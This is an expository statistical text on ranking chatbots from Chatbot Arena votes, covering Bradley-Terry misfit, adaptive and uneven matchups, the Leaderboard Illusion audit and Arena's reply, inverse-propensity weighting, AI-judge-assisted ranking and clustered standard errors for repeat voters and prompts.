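Tang and colleagues tested whether the Bradley-Terry model fits 1,493,621 Chatbot Arena battles among 129 models. Their first test used the scores of the two models in each battle, estimated from the other half of the data, as predictors and didn't reject Bradley-Terry. A second test used a pair of predictors in a form that can represent cycles and rejected it with a p-value of 0.001. Doubling the p-value to account for the two tests still leaves strong evidence of misfit.

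They also ran a test that remains valid when earlier results influence later matchups. It used each model's running Elo rating as a predictor and rejected one score per model, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. A running rating can also reflect changes over time in the models, the voters or the prompts, so one score per model may still fit the votes at any given moment.

With over a million votes, a test can detect a misfit too small to matter, so it is more useful to measure how much better a richer model predicts. Tang and colleagues compared Elo, which uses one score per player, with a system that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles. Lower loss means better predictions, and always guessing 50% gives a loss of 0.693.

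| Data | One score | Several numbers per player | Separate rate for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |
| Hearthstone card decks | 0.6898 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |

Allowing cycles clearly helped in Hearthstone, a game in which some decks are built to counter others, but not in the arena, even though each model there had about 23,000 votes on average. This is decent evidence against strong cycles in the overall votes. Tang and colleagues didn't count individual cycles, and they point out that testing transitivity directly is hard when most pairs have never been compared.

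Ameli and colleagues reached a similar result with 1,374,996 comparisons on 3,455 pairs. They extended the Bradley-Terry model to let some pairs have noisier results than others, which raised the number of parameters from 129 to 645. The typical error fell from 29.7 to 17.4 votes per pair on the votes used for fitting, but only from 27.4 to 27.1 on held-out votes, where a second measure of error got slightly worse.

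The richer model lowered the average loss on the fitted votes by 0.0005. For near-even matchups, that corresponds roughly to a typical error of 1.6 percentage points in the win rate, or 11 rating points. That error could easily reorder the leading models on Arena's main leaderboard, but would be less likely to create a 25-point lead.

A low average error doesn't show that the Bradley-Terry model fits votes on safety-related answers. Ethical refusals made up under 3% of the answers in Pasch's arena data, so the model could fit votes on refusals very badly with little effect on its average error.

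### Alternatives and what they cost

An analyst can drop Bradley-Terry and instead report each model's average win rate against a fixed pool of opponents, known as its Borda score. This score has a clear meaning even when preferences form cycles, but it depends on the pool. In the three-model example, A scores 65% and B scores 57.5%. Adding a second copy of C raises these scores to 70% and 60%, though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed. The analyst should therefore choose the pool before seeing the votes.

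Borda scores also need votes on every pair, and about a third of the pairs in the safety slice would have none. Makur and Singh note that missing pairs make the definition of a Borda score ambiguous, and that Borda rankings can then disagree with Bradley-Terry rankings even if the Bradley-Terry model is true.

**Direct win rates.** For a claim about A and B alone, their head-to-head win rate is the simplest answer. It doesn't depend on other opponents, and in the example it correctly gives 50%. But it ignores all the other votes, and the direct win rates for a full set of models may not form a consistent ranking. It also doesn't solve the problem of mixed prompts, since the 50% averages win rates of 20% and 80% on different kinds of prompts.

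**Prompt-dependent scores.** Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, let each model's score vary with the prompt:

score of model i on prompt x = b_i + x · c_i.

Here x lists the prompt's features, b_i is a baseline and c_i holds the effect of each feature on model i. They fitted this to about 140,000 arena comparisons, using ten models and ten category tags such as code, creativity and math. Grok-4 ranked first on a mixture of creative tags and last on a complex coding mixture, and its 95% rank confidence set contained a single rank in both cases. Qwen-Max ranked ninth on the creative mixture and second on the coding one.

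Most of the other results were much less certain. On problem-solving prompts, DeepSeek-R1 ranked first, but its confidence set ran from first to eighth. Amazon Nova ranked eighth, with a set that covered all ten places. The method estimates eleven numbers per model, compared with one in the ordinary fit, and it assumes that the effects of different tags add together. None of the ten tags concerns safety, so an analyst would first have to label the prompts for it.

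Avelar Menendez and colleagues also fitted scores that varied with prompt length, using five models from an older arena dataset. GPT-4-1106 clearly ranked first on short prompts. On prompts longer than 1,127 tokens, the votes showed no clear difference between any of the five.

For the safety slice, the simplest version of this test fits separate scores for dangerous and harmless prompts. With 1,000 votes of each type, the standard error of A's lead is 84 points within each type, up from 60 when the types are combined. The difference between the two leads has a standard error of 119 points, so the test would detect only a large change in the models' order between prompt types.

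**Mixtures of voters.** If the disagreement lies between groups of people, a mixture model can give each group its own scores:

P(i beats j) = Σ w_h / (1 + exp(−(s_i^h − s_j^h))),

where w_h is the share of voters in group h and s_i^h is that group's score for model i. When the platform records who voted, as HUMAINE does, the analyst can fit each group separately. When it doesn't, the fit has to infer the groups from the votes, and Fang and colleagues call such models "notoriously difficult to analyze". Two hidden groups judging three models need five free numbers, but the three pooled win rates can't determine five numbers. Repeated votes from the same people would help, because they show which preferences go together.

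An analyst who fits a mixture must also decide whose preferences should count. Weighting the groups by their share of the votes reproduces the pooled win rates, so the original problem remains.

### The case for keeping one score

Statisticians rarely expect a model to be exactly true, and using a single score can help prediction when votes are scarce. In simulations by Tang and colleagues, simple ratings predicted better than flexible ones on sparse data even when the Bradley-Terry model was false, because the flexible systems had too many numbers to estimate. On the real datasets, the flexible systems typically predicted poorly until there were about 1,000 games per player. The safety slice has about 33 votes per model, so replacing its scores with 1,770 separate win rates, one for each pair of models, would probably make its predictions worse.

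Bradley-Terry scores also add little information beyond the average win rates. Fang and colleagues note that, among all tables of pairwise win rates that preserve each model's average, the Bradley-Terry table has the greatest total entropy, so its predictions are as uncertain as those averages allow. When every pair is compared equally often, it is a reasonable default for someone who knows each model's average performance but nothing about particular pairs.

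Rankings near the top also seem fairly robust to the choice of statistical model. Ameli and colleagues compared rankings from 12 such models and found that the leading chatbots kept stable positions, while lower-ranked ones moved more.

These are good reasons to use one score to choose a general-purpose assistant, where the buyer cares about average preference over many kinds of prompt. They are much weaker reasons to use one score for a safety claim. In the slice with two types of prompt, B leads A by about 240 points on dangerous requests and trails by about 240 on harmless ones. With an even set of matchups, the single score puts A 37 points ahead, which doesn't describe how the models compare on either type.

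## Correct for uneven and adaptive matchups

The 37-point lead in the three-model example depends on every pair being shown equally often. Arena shows some pairs more often than others because visitors want to try new and strong models, and because another vote on a lopsided pair adds little information. These uneven matchups shift the best-fitting scores, but reweighting the votes can undo the shift if every pair had some chance of appearing and the platform recorded that chance.

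### How Arena chooses pairs

*Chatbot Arena* gives the sampling rule from 2024. The chance of showing pair a next was proportional to

√(v_a / n_a) − √(v_a / (n_a + 1)),

where n_a is the number of votes the pair already had and v_a is the estimated variance of its win rate. The difference measures how much one more vote would narrow the pair's confidence interval. If two pairs have the same variance, one with 10 votes is about 30 times as likely to come up next as one with 100, so the rule evens out the counts over time.

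In a simulation based on real votes, random matchups needed 54% more votes than the adaptive rule to estimate the table of win rates to a set precision. To estimate the scores, they needed only 5% more (17,200 votes against 16,400). A platform that mainly publishes scores would therefore gain little from the rule.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Arena, found no evidence that the platform was still using it. Under Arena's current policy, a public model's chance of appearing is "typically uniform", with adjustments for leaderboard integrity and user experience. The April version of the policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), gives the example of extra sampling for new or leading public models. Neither version states how large the adjustments are.

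On Arena, every battle must include at least one public model, and up to 80% of battles may also include an unreleased one. Developers may test several unreleased variants under anonymous labels and withdraw them. Arena can retire a model when its developer withdraws access, a newer version exists, or several companies offer cheaper and strictly better models.

### What the audit found

Singh and colleagues combined about two million battles with old leaderboard tables, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The paper discloses that Cohere, where eight of the 13 authors worked, had submitted models to the leaderboard.

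Arena's public data leaves out private tests. To find these tests, the researchers ran a script that entered about 150 battles a day between January and March 2025 and asked both models in each battle who had made them. The script collected 5,864 battles, which gave a rough measure of how often each model appeared. For each of five providers, the table shows the busiest day recorded for any one of its models.

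| Provider | Model | Appearances that day | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | enigma (private) | 52 of 152 | 34% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 preview | 34 of 100 | 34% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 29 of 179 | 16% |
| Allen AI | Tülu 3 8B | 6 of 175 | 3.4% |
| Reka | margherita-plain (private) | 5 of 151 | 3.3% |

Because the samples are small, GPT-4.5's true share that day could have been from about 25% to 44%, and Tülu's from 2% to 7%. The gap is too wide to be noise alone, but both figures are peaks, and GPT-4.5's came the day after the date in its name. They show that some models got far more traffic on some days, but they are weaker evidence about a typical month.

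The audit estimates that over the whole period OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7% and 41 fully open-source models shared 8.9%.

The audit also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing by spring 2025, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. Retirement affected 80% of proprietary models, 88% of open-weight models and 89% of open-source models, a modest difference between groups. The total matters a lot for the comparison graph because, if only 38 models were still active, new votes could cover only 703 of the 29,403 possible pairs, or 2.4%.

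The researchers attributed 27 of the private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon. All of Meta's appeared in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The researchers based these attributions on the models' descriptions of themselves, so some may be wrong, and they couldn't attribute another 14 variants.

### What the practices do to scores

Singh and colleagues simulated retiring a model from a leaderboard, using four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type but only 20% on the second. The battles started with mostly the first type and shifted towards the second. When D retired halfway through the 2,000 battles, the fit ranked A and D too low and B and C too high compared with the ranking when all four models stayed to the end. This happened because D left before the tasks on which it usually beat B became common.

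Something similar could happen on the real site. The share of non-English prompts grew from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model retired in 2023 has a score based mostly on English prompts.

Another simulation compared a dense comparison graph with a sparse one, using seven models and 2,000 battles. The dense graph recovered the true order, and the sparse one misplaced four of the models. This is weaker evidence of a flaw in the method, because the simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly. More votes would have corrected the order as long as the sparse graph was connected. The problem in that case is a large standard error, which a valid confidence interval would show.

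The researchers simulated a developer who privately tests many variants and publishes only the best score. The paper's summary box reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, but its main text and appendix report about 50 points from 20 variants.

In a test on the real site, two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. Two different versions of Aya Vision 32B scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Judging by the published intervals, and treating the errors as independent, the first gap is 1.1 standard errors and the second is 2.2. The gap between the identical copies is consistent with chance, so a developer who can publish the higher-scoring copy gains places without improving the model.

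The audit also tested whether access to arena prompts helps developers train for the arena. Increasing the share of arena data in a model's fine-tuning set from 0% to 70% raised its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 arena prompts. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%.

### Arena's reply

Arena disputed six claims and added a clarification.

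It objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave its own, 40.9%. The two figures differ mostly because the two sides define "open" differently. The audit's 8.9% covers only fully open-source models, and adding its open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

Arena pointed out that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated variants themselves, so the 100-point gain from private testing was not evidence about the site. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. The formula in the audit's appendix gives a fairly close figure, about 18 points, if all 50 variants are equally good. Larger gains require variants that differ in quality, and much of the gain then comes from selecting a model that voters do prefer. Arena's argument about the size of the gain is stronger, but even 11 points exceeds the seven-point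 gap between first and second place in November 2026, and picking the best of several noisy scores creates selection bias whatever the site's policy.

On the identical copies, Arena noted that their intervals overlap. That is right, and it doesn't answer the concern about choosing between them.

Arena denied favoring big laboratories. It said that any developer could submit as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine since January 2025. The audit found no private models from academic laboratories, which could reflect a lack of either access or interest. Arena also denied having an unstated policy, pointing to the rules for unreleased models it had published in March 2024. But in the same reply, it promised to "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants, which suggests that the earlier rules hadn't made this clear.

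Arena objected to the fine-tuning experiment because a language model, rather than human voters, judges Arena-Hard. The experiment does support the narrower claim that arena data helps on arena-style prompts, but it can't be used to estimate how many leaderboard points a developer would gain.

In its clarification, Arena confirmed that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve the user experience. Both sides therefore agree that matchups are uneven.

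Arena has since changed some of its practices. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* introduced a public list of retired models from June 15, 2025, and in September Arena began marking scores from anonymous tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena has not adopted the audit's main recommendation, a ban on withdrawing private results, or its suggested cap of about three variants per provider.

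The tested model can also differ from the released one. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Developers who want a score before public release must now confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. A safety claim needs this check because a variant tuned to please voters may refuse less often than the product people use.

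### Weight each vote by its chance of appearing

Inverse-propensity weighting divides each vote's contribution by the probability that the platform would show that pair. The fit then maximizes

Σ ℓ_t / π_t,

where ℓ_t is the log-likelihood of vote t and π_t is the probability, at that moment, of the pair the voter saw. *Chatbot Arena* proposed this weighting in 2024.

Suppose one pair of models has a 2% chance of appearing in each battle and another has a 0.2% chance. In 1,000 battles, they collect about 20 votes and 2 votes. Each vote is weighted by the inverse of its pair's probability, which gives weights of 50 and 500, so each pair contributes a total of about 1,000. Every pair therefore counts equally on average, however the platform divides its traffic.

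In the three-model example, showing A against B ten times as often as the other pairs cut A's fitted lead to 5 points, and weighting restores it to 37. Because each model now faces the same mix of opponents, Tang and colleagues' theorem applies, so the scores rank models by average win rate. Weighting doesn't make the Bradley-Terry model true, though. A still has a 37-point lead over a model it beats only half the time.

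The price is precision. If half the pairs appear ten times as often as the rest, 10 of every 11 votes fall on the common pairs with weight 1, and the other one gets weight 10. A standard formula for the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted votes that would be as informative, is

(Σw)² / Σw².

For 11 votes, this gives 20² / 110 = 3.6, about a third of the actual number. At the same ratio, the 2,000 votes in the hypothetical safety slice would count as about 660, and the standard error of a typical gap would rise from 60 points to 104.

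Weighting reduces the effective sample less when the sampling policy is milder. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* models Arena's practice by giving the top 30% of models triple weight in sampling, so a pair of top models appears nine times as often as a pair from the rest. With 60 models, correcting for this imbalance by weighting votes would leave an effective sample about 62% as large as the original.

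If the Bradley-Terry model were exactly true, weighting would be pointless, because the unweighted fit would converge to the same scores with less noise. An analyst should report both fits. When they differ by much more than chance allows, the result depends on which models were paired, and the weighted gap at least estimates a stated quantity.

### Pairs that never met

Arena claims in its policy that "no matter how the sampling probabilities are set, the Arena scores remain unbiased". That can't hold when a pair's sampling probability is zero, because reweighting can't replace votes that were never collected.

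If A and B never meet in the three-model example, the fitted lead of A over B is 133 points. With equal matchups, the lead would also be 133 points if A beat B 68% of the time, but only 37 points if A beat B 50% of the time. The votes collected without A-B matchups would be the same in both cases.

In the arena votes that Ameli and colleagues analyzed, which covered 129 models, 3,455 of the 8,256 possible pairs (42%) had been compared. A model retired in 2024 will never be compared with one added in 2026. LMArena describes a reweighting feature in its ranking code that helps models with fewer battles, but reweighting can only change how much existing votes count.

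An analyst can either limit the target to a pool of models that have all been compared with one another, which loses some votes, or keep every model and state that the scores rely on the Bradley-Terry model for pairs that were never compared. Refitting with several plausible win rates for those pairs would show how much the score gap depends on them.

Votes from different periods raise a similar problem. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes cast since July 1. Weighting by pair doesn't adjust for the prompts people sent during the weeks when a pair was active.

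### Probabilities inside a safety slice

A platform's published pair probabilities may be wrong for a safety slice, the subset of votes on harmful prompts. Suppose a pair has a 5% chance of appearing in the month after a launch and 0.5% in the other eleven months, for a yearly average of 0.875%. If harmful prompts are twice as common in the launch month, because people are testing the new model's limits, the pair's share of the slice is 1.19%. Weighting votes by the inverse of the yearly figure would then give the pair 36% too much influence.

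Knowing the probability of drawing each pair at the time of the vote would solve this, as long as the platform draws pairs independently of the prompt. An analyst without a log of these probabilities can estimate pair frequencies week by week from all the platform's votes, which are far more numerous than those in the slice. Counts from the slice are a poor substitute because they would give a pair with one vote the same total weight as a pair with five, and a pair without votes no weight.

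Selecting votes by the models' answers makes the matchups more uneven. Suppose an analysis keeps only battles in which at least one model refused. If refusals are independent, two models that each refuse one request in five will have 36% of their battles included, while two that each refuse one in fifty will have only 4%. Even if the platform drew every pair equally often, the analysis would include nine times as many battles from the more cautious pair. The platform's sampling probabilities don't account for this selection, so the analysis should select battles by prompt labels instead.

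### When earlier votes decide the next matchup

The theory so far treats the number of votes on each pair as fixed before voting starts. An adaptive platform uses incoming votes to choose the next pair, so a model's early luck affects how many votes it gets.

Suppose a site shows a new model once against an equal rival. If the model loses, the site drops it. If it wins, the site shows the pair once more. The model finishes with 0 wins from 1 vote half the time, 1 from 2 a quarter of the time, and 2 from 2 the remaining quarter. Its average observed win rate is 37.5%, even though it had a 50% chance of winning each vote, because a first loss ends the voting while a first win is averaged with a second vote.

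Even when matchups adapt to earlier votes, the next vote's error averages zero given everything that came before it, because the platform picks the pair before the voter chooses. Mathematicians call the running total of such errors a martingale. By the martingale central limit theorem, this total is approximately normal if no single vote dominates it and its accumulated variance, suitably scaled, approaches a constant.

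*Chatbot Arena* lists two conditions for using this theorem. Each pair's probability must stay above some positive floor, and the probabilities must converge as voting continues. The floor keeps the weights from becoming enormous. Dropping a model after one loss, as the site does, violates the floor condition, and so does retiring a model.

*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* tested how much weighting helps. Its simulation used ten models and 10,000 votes, and a reward model (a program that scores answers) replaced the voters. Every policy for choosing matchups picked a random pair at least 10% of the time. The table gives the lowest coverage among the 45 gaps between models, for intervals that should contain the true gap 90% of the time.

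| How the platform picked the other pairs | Unweighted votes | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Among the current top five | 40% | 88% |
| Favoring close scores | 50% | 87% |
| Chatbot Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% |
| Triple weight for the top 30% | 72% | 88% |

The unweighted fit does well only under the 2024 rule, which spreads votes almost evenly. Most of its failures under the other rules are probably due to the shifted target, since a single score per model doesn't fit these simulated preferences exactly. The experiment drew prompts from a fixed set, which makes ranking easier than in the real arena, where the mix of prompts changes over time.

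### Checking the scores as votes arrive

These intervals are valid only if the analysis time is chosen in advance. A developer who checks the leaderboard every week and announces a lead as soon as the interval excludes zero is more likely to announce a false one. If two models are equal and each check uses a 5% test, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% after five evenly spaced checks and 25% after twenty.

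Anytime-valid methods allow continuous checking. The simplest works like a bet against the claim that A wins at most half its direct battles with B. The developer starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.072 whenever A wins and by 0.928 whenever B wins. If the claim is true, the stake can't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can stop as soon as the stake reaches 20.

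The guarantee holds even if earlier votes influence when the pair appears, because it depends only on the average result of the next bet. If A's true lead is 25 points, the stake takes almost 1,200 direct votes on average to reach 20. That is reasonable compared with the 1,500 votes a fixed-size test needs for an 80% chance of success, but the bet is one-sided and its size is based on a good guess at A's win rate. A badly chosen bet is still valid but takes longer.

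Extending this to a full ranking is harder because many pairs share the same scores. Gu and colleagues (2026) developed anytime-valid ranking for adaptively chosen comparisons, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) also proposes anytime-valid leaderboards, and *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) proposes them for benchmarks.

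### PP-Rank and the limits of an AI judge

PP-Rank, the method that *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* introduces, tries to recover some of the precision that weighting loses. It adds predictions from an AI judge on prompts that nobody voted on, then uses the human votes to correct the judge. For the win rate of a single pair, the estimate is

λ × (judge's average prediction on the unvoted prompts) + (1/T) Σ (y_t − λ f_t) / π_t.

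T is the total number of votes, and the sum covers only the votes on this pair. For vote t, y_t is the human choice, f_t is the judge's prediction, and π_t is the probability of selecting this pair. The number λ sets how much the estimate relies on the judge.

Suppose the judge predicts that A will win 60% of the prompts without votes. For the prompts with votes, it predicted 62%, but people chose A only 54% of the time, a gap of 8 points. With λ at 1 and a fixed pair probability, the estimate is roughly 60 − 8 = 52%. The judge's bias cancels out, and its predictions correct for the voted prompts happening to suit A slightly better than usual.

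PP-Rank applies the same correction to the equations for Bradley-Terry scores and chooses λ from the data. If the judge is useless, λ is near zero and the result is close to the ordinary weighted fit. In large samples, the total variance of the estimated scores is never higher than with human votes alone.

In the simulation with ten models, PP-Rank's coverage stayed within one percentage point of the weighted fit's. With the top-five policy, PP-Rank cut the average interval width by 19%. When the platform instead chose matchups to find the best model, PP-Rank identified that model and ruled out the other nine in 74% of runs. Human votes alone did so in 52% of runs with those matchups and 38% with uniform matchups, so the choice of matchups helped too.

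The paper proves a limit on how far a platform can replace human votes on expensive or unpopular models with the judge's predictions. If a pair's probability of appearing shrinks to zero and human choices on it remain partly unpredictable, no well-behaved ("regular") estimator of its win rate can have errors that shrink at the usual rate of 1/√T. This is because direct votes on the pair become an ever smaller share of the total, and no other data show how its voters depart from the judge. It is still possible to learn the win rate more slowly. Random human matchups would be unnecessary only if the judge predicted every individual vote.

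Savings from a cheaper sampling policy depend heavily on the judge. In a separate simulation with four models, PP-Rank cut the cost of running them by 53% with a judge given the true preference probabilities, 14% with a middling judge and 0.2% with an uninformative one, at about the same precision. Pasch found that GPT-4o and human voters disagree sharply on refusals, so a safety analyst should expect to keep paying for human votes on them.

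### Spending a fixed budget of votes

Someone who can choose the matchups avoids most of these difficulties. If the claim is only about A and B, the best use of a vote is nearly always to compare them directly. The table assumes 1,000 near-even votes and no earlier data. Its last column gives the number of votes needed for the 95% interval around an estimated 25-point lead to exclude zero.

| Use of the votes | Standard error with 1,000 votes | Votes needed |
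|---|---|---|
| All on A against B | 11 points | 740 |
| Half direct, half through shared opponents | 14 points | 1,190 |
| All through shared opponents | 22 points | 2,970 |
| Spread evenly over 60 models | 84 points | 44,000 |

Comparing two models through a shared opponent takes four times as many votes as comparing them directly for the same precision, because each of the two matchups gets only half the votes and their variances add. Using more shared opponents doesn't change the total, but it protects against one odd opponent, such as a model that refuses everything.

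The advice changes when the claim covers several models. Suppose a developer wants to compare three candidates with one reference model. Splitting 1,000 votes among the three pairs that include the reference estimates each candidate's gap from the reference with a standard error of 19 points. Spreading the votes over all six pairs keeps that standard error at 19 points and lowers the standard error of the gaps between candidates from 27 points to 19. Using all six pairs is better if the Bradley-Terry model roughly holds. If refusal styles make that doubtful, direct votes on the pairs in the claim are safer.

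A few indirect votes also help test whether the Bradley-Terry model fits. If all 2,000 votes compare A with B directly, the standard error of the gap between them is 7.8 points. Moving 400 of those votes to matchups with shared opponents raises it only to 8.4 and lets the analyst compare the direct gap with the indirect one. The difference between the two gaps has a standard error of 36 points, so this test would almost always detect the 133-point mismatch in the three-model example.

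The platform should fix the number of votes on each pair before voting starts, randomize the order of matchups, and use the same prompts for every pair. If the plan must adapt, the platform should log every matchup's selection probability and keep each one above a set minimum. For the hypothetical claim, the developer could collect 1,000 direct votes on dangerous prompts and 1,000 on harmless ones. Each lead would have a standard error of 11 points, compared with 84 in the slice. The difference between the two leads would have a standard error of about 16 points instead of 119, with the same total of 2,000 votes.

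## Check whether the votes are independent and unbiased

The 11-point standard error for 1,000 direct votes on A and B assumes independent and identically distributed votes. Independence means that an unexpected choice of A doesn't help predict the next vote, and identical distribution means that all votes come from the same mix of people, prompts and model versions. Crowd platforms break both assumptions. Related votes usually make the standard error too small, while a changing mix, or a habit that many voters share, can shift the gap between A and B.

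### Several votes from one person

Arena lets visitors vote as many times as they like. Someone who hates being refused will apply that preference to every vote, so ten votes from that person carry less information than one vote each from ten people.

Suppose every voter casts m votes on A against B, and any two votes from the same voter have correlation r. The variance of the estimated gap then grows by a factor called the design effect:

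1 + (m − 1)r.

With five votes per voter and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.1 = 1.4. The interval widens by a factor of √1.4, or 18%, and the standard error for 1,000 votes rises from 11 points to 13.

Moderate disagreement is enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. For example, half the voters could pick A 66% of the time and the other half 34%. If those rates were 80% and 20%, which seems possible on prompts where some people want compliance and others want caution, the correlation would be 0.36. The table shows how many times wider the interval should be.

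| Votes per voter | 66–34 split | 80–20 split |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 50 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

The first row matches the early arena. The January 2024 totals in *Chatbot Arena* average about 2.7 votes per user, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) reports a similar ratio, with 53,000 votes from 19,000 IP addresses.

But a simple average of votes per person understates the effect of the heaviest voters. When people cast different numbers of votes, m in the formula should be Σm²/Σm, which averages over votes instead of voters. *3D Arena* (2025), a study of a platform for comparing AI-generated 3D objects, reports a mean of 15.2 votes per user and a median of 8. Of its 8,096 users, 62% cast at most 10 votes and 3.7% cast more than 50. If the lightest group averaged 5 votes and the middle group 22, the heaviest averaged about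 120 and cast 30% of all votes. m would then be at least 50, so the last row of the table would apply. *3D Arena* cites the same figures as a sign of broad engagement, but a small group can still account for most of the error.

This problem is much smaller when the platform spreads each person's votes over many models. In the hypothetical slice of 60 models, only about one vote in 15 involves A or B, and the other votes barely affect the gap between them. With five votes per voter and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is about 1.03. A direct comparison gives far more precision per vote but is also far more affected by repeat voters, so a developer who commissions one should recruit many people and ask each for only a few votes.

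### Clustering by voter and by prompt

An analyst who knows which votes belong together can estimate their effect without guessing r. The clustered sandwich replaces the filling J with

J = Σ_g u_g u_gᵀ, where u_g = Σ (y − p)(e_i − e_j).

The inner sum runs over one voter's votes and the outer sum over voters. If someone casts five near-even votes on A against B and picks A every time, each error is 0.5. The ordinary sandwich squares each error and then adds the squares, giving 1.25. The clustered version adds the errors first and then squares the total, giving 2.5² = 6.25. If the same person picks A three times and B twice, most of the errors cancel and the clustered contribution is 0.25.

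Votes also need to be clustered by prompt when several people judge the same one. An ambiguous conversation can mislead many judges at once, which is why *RankJudge* clusters its results. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) simulated five AI judges comparing the same pairs of answers. Intervals that ignored the shared prompts contained the true win rate 83% to 84% of the time instead of 95%, about what a design effect of 2 would produce. Clustering by prompt raised coverage to between 94% and 95%.

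In an open arena, each prompt usually gets one vote. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a reworked version of a public vote release, notes that different pairs of models almost never share a prompt. A planned study might instead collect several votes per prompt. If 1,000 direct votes cover 100 prompts with ten votes each, and votes on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 2.8 and the standard error rises from 11 points to 18. Using 1,000 prompts with one vote each would avoid this increase.

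When both voters and prompts repeat across votes, the analyst can add the variance clustered by voter to the variance clustered by prompt. The analyst then subtracts the variance clustered by each combination of voter and prompt, because the sum counts it twice. These methods need at least a few dozen clusters, and they work poorly if one cluster holds a large share of the votes.

### When the platform withholds voter identities

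Some vote releases include an anonymous ID for each voter. LMSYS's *chatbot_arena_conversations*, from 2023, includes the voter's ID with each of its 33,000 conversations. LMArena (2025) released about 140,000 votes with a session ID, which links votes in one continuous conversation but can't link two visits by the same person. The French arena Compar:IA releases neither voter IDs nor session IDs.

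Zilinskas and colleagues worked around this by resampling whole weeks of Compar:IA votes. This keeps a one-time visitor's votes together but splits up the votes of someone who returns in another week. For the effect of bold text, the interval was about 30% wider than when they resampled single votes in their simplest fit, but slightly narrower in a fuller fit. They present the weekly resampling as a check on changes over time and say that it can't replace clustering by user.

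The analyst can also calculate how large the design effect would have to be to make the lead statistically insignificant. A 40-point lead with a standard error of 11 points stays significant at the 5% level until the design effect reaches about 3.5. If the correlation r is 0.1, that would take an average m of about 26 votes per voter. The analyst can estimate r from an older release with voter IDs, then ask the platform for the vote-weighted average m, which it can share without identifying anyone.

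### Near-copies and long conversations

Arena's filter for repeated prompts detects identical texts, so a reworded copy may pass. People share prompts designed to get around safeguards, so many of the votes in a safety slice could come from small variations on a few templates. If 100 of 1,000 direct votes come from five templates with 20 votes each, and votes on one template have a correlation of 0.3, the interval should be 25% wider than if all the votes were independent. Grouping prompts by similarity of meaning and clustering by group would account for this correlation.

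Votes from the same conversation are related because earlier votes affect what later models see. Since May 2025, LMArena has let people continue a conversation after voting, and both models in the next pair get the winning answer from the previous round as context. After a tie, each new model gets the previous answer from its own side. About 70% of votes in the 2025 release are the first in their session, and the longest session has 118 votes. Every vote counts towards the scores, including later ones in a session.

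Later votes also change the gap. LMArena found that including them lowered the scores of all the Gemini models and raised those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less between the first and second votes when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model.

The effect could be larger on harmful prompts. Voters usually prefer compliance to refusal, so the second round will often begin with a conversation in which a model has already complied. This makes the test harder for both new models than it was for the first pair, and a refusal may look inconsistent to the voter. Keeping only first votes removes this problem and the correlation between votes in the same session, but it discards about 30% of the data, which raises the standard error by 20%.

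### Changing voters, prompts and models

Voters may become harder to please as models improve. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) looks for rising standards in votes on frozen models, which don't change over time. For each frozen model with at least 10,000 votes over four months, the researchers use pairs that don't include it to estimate the monthly change in "both are bad" votes. They subtract this shared change and test whether the model's own votes still show a trend. A remaining trend would mean the shift in standards affects some models more than others.

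Even a shift that affects all models equally can change the rating gaps between them. Suppose A beats B in 60% of the votes that have a winner, and the share of ties and "both are bad" votes rises from 30% to 50%. If the analyst counts these as half-wins, A's lead falls from 49 points to 35, although nobody's preference between A and B has changed.

The same study tests whether one battle affects the next. The platform picks the models, so the strength of the pair a voter saw last is close to random. This lets the researchers check whether voters judge a pair more harshly after seeing a stronger model. If voters do, their consecutive votes are not independent, even when the prompts are unrelated.

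The mix of prompts can seem to change when only the labeling has changed. In LMArena's data, the share of prompts labeled as instruction following fell sharply, largely because the platform had replaced the AI model that assigned the labels. The new model applied the label to fewer prompts but was right more often. An analyst who selects a subset of safety-related prompts should therefore relabel all the prompts with one version of one tool. The prompts themselves can also change. The platform says the two-model battles it now inserts into ordinary chats contain longer and harder prompts.

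A model can change while its name stays the same. Arena's policy lets a developer choose a system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. In August 2026, Arena updated the scores of two image models to reflect how they run on their developer's servers instead of an outside host. It has also filtered out rare battles in which a model faced itself because the site was serving it from two places.

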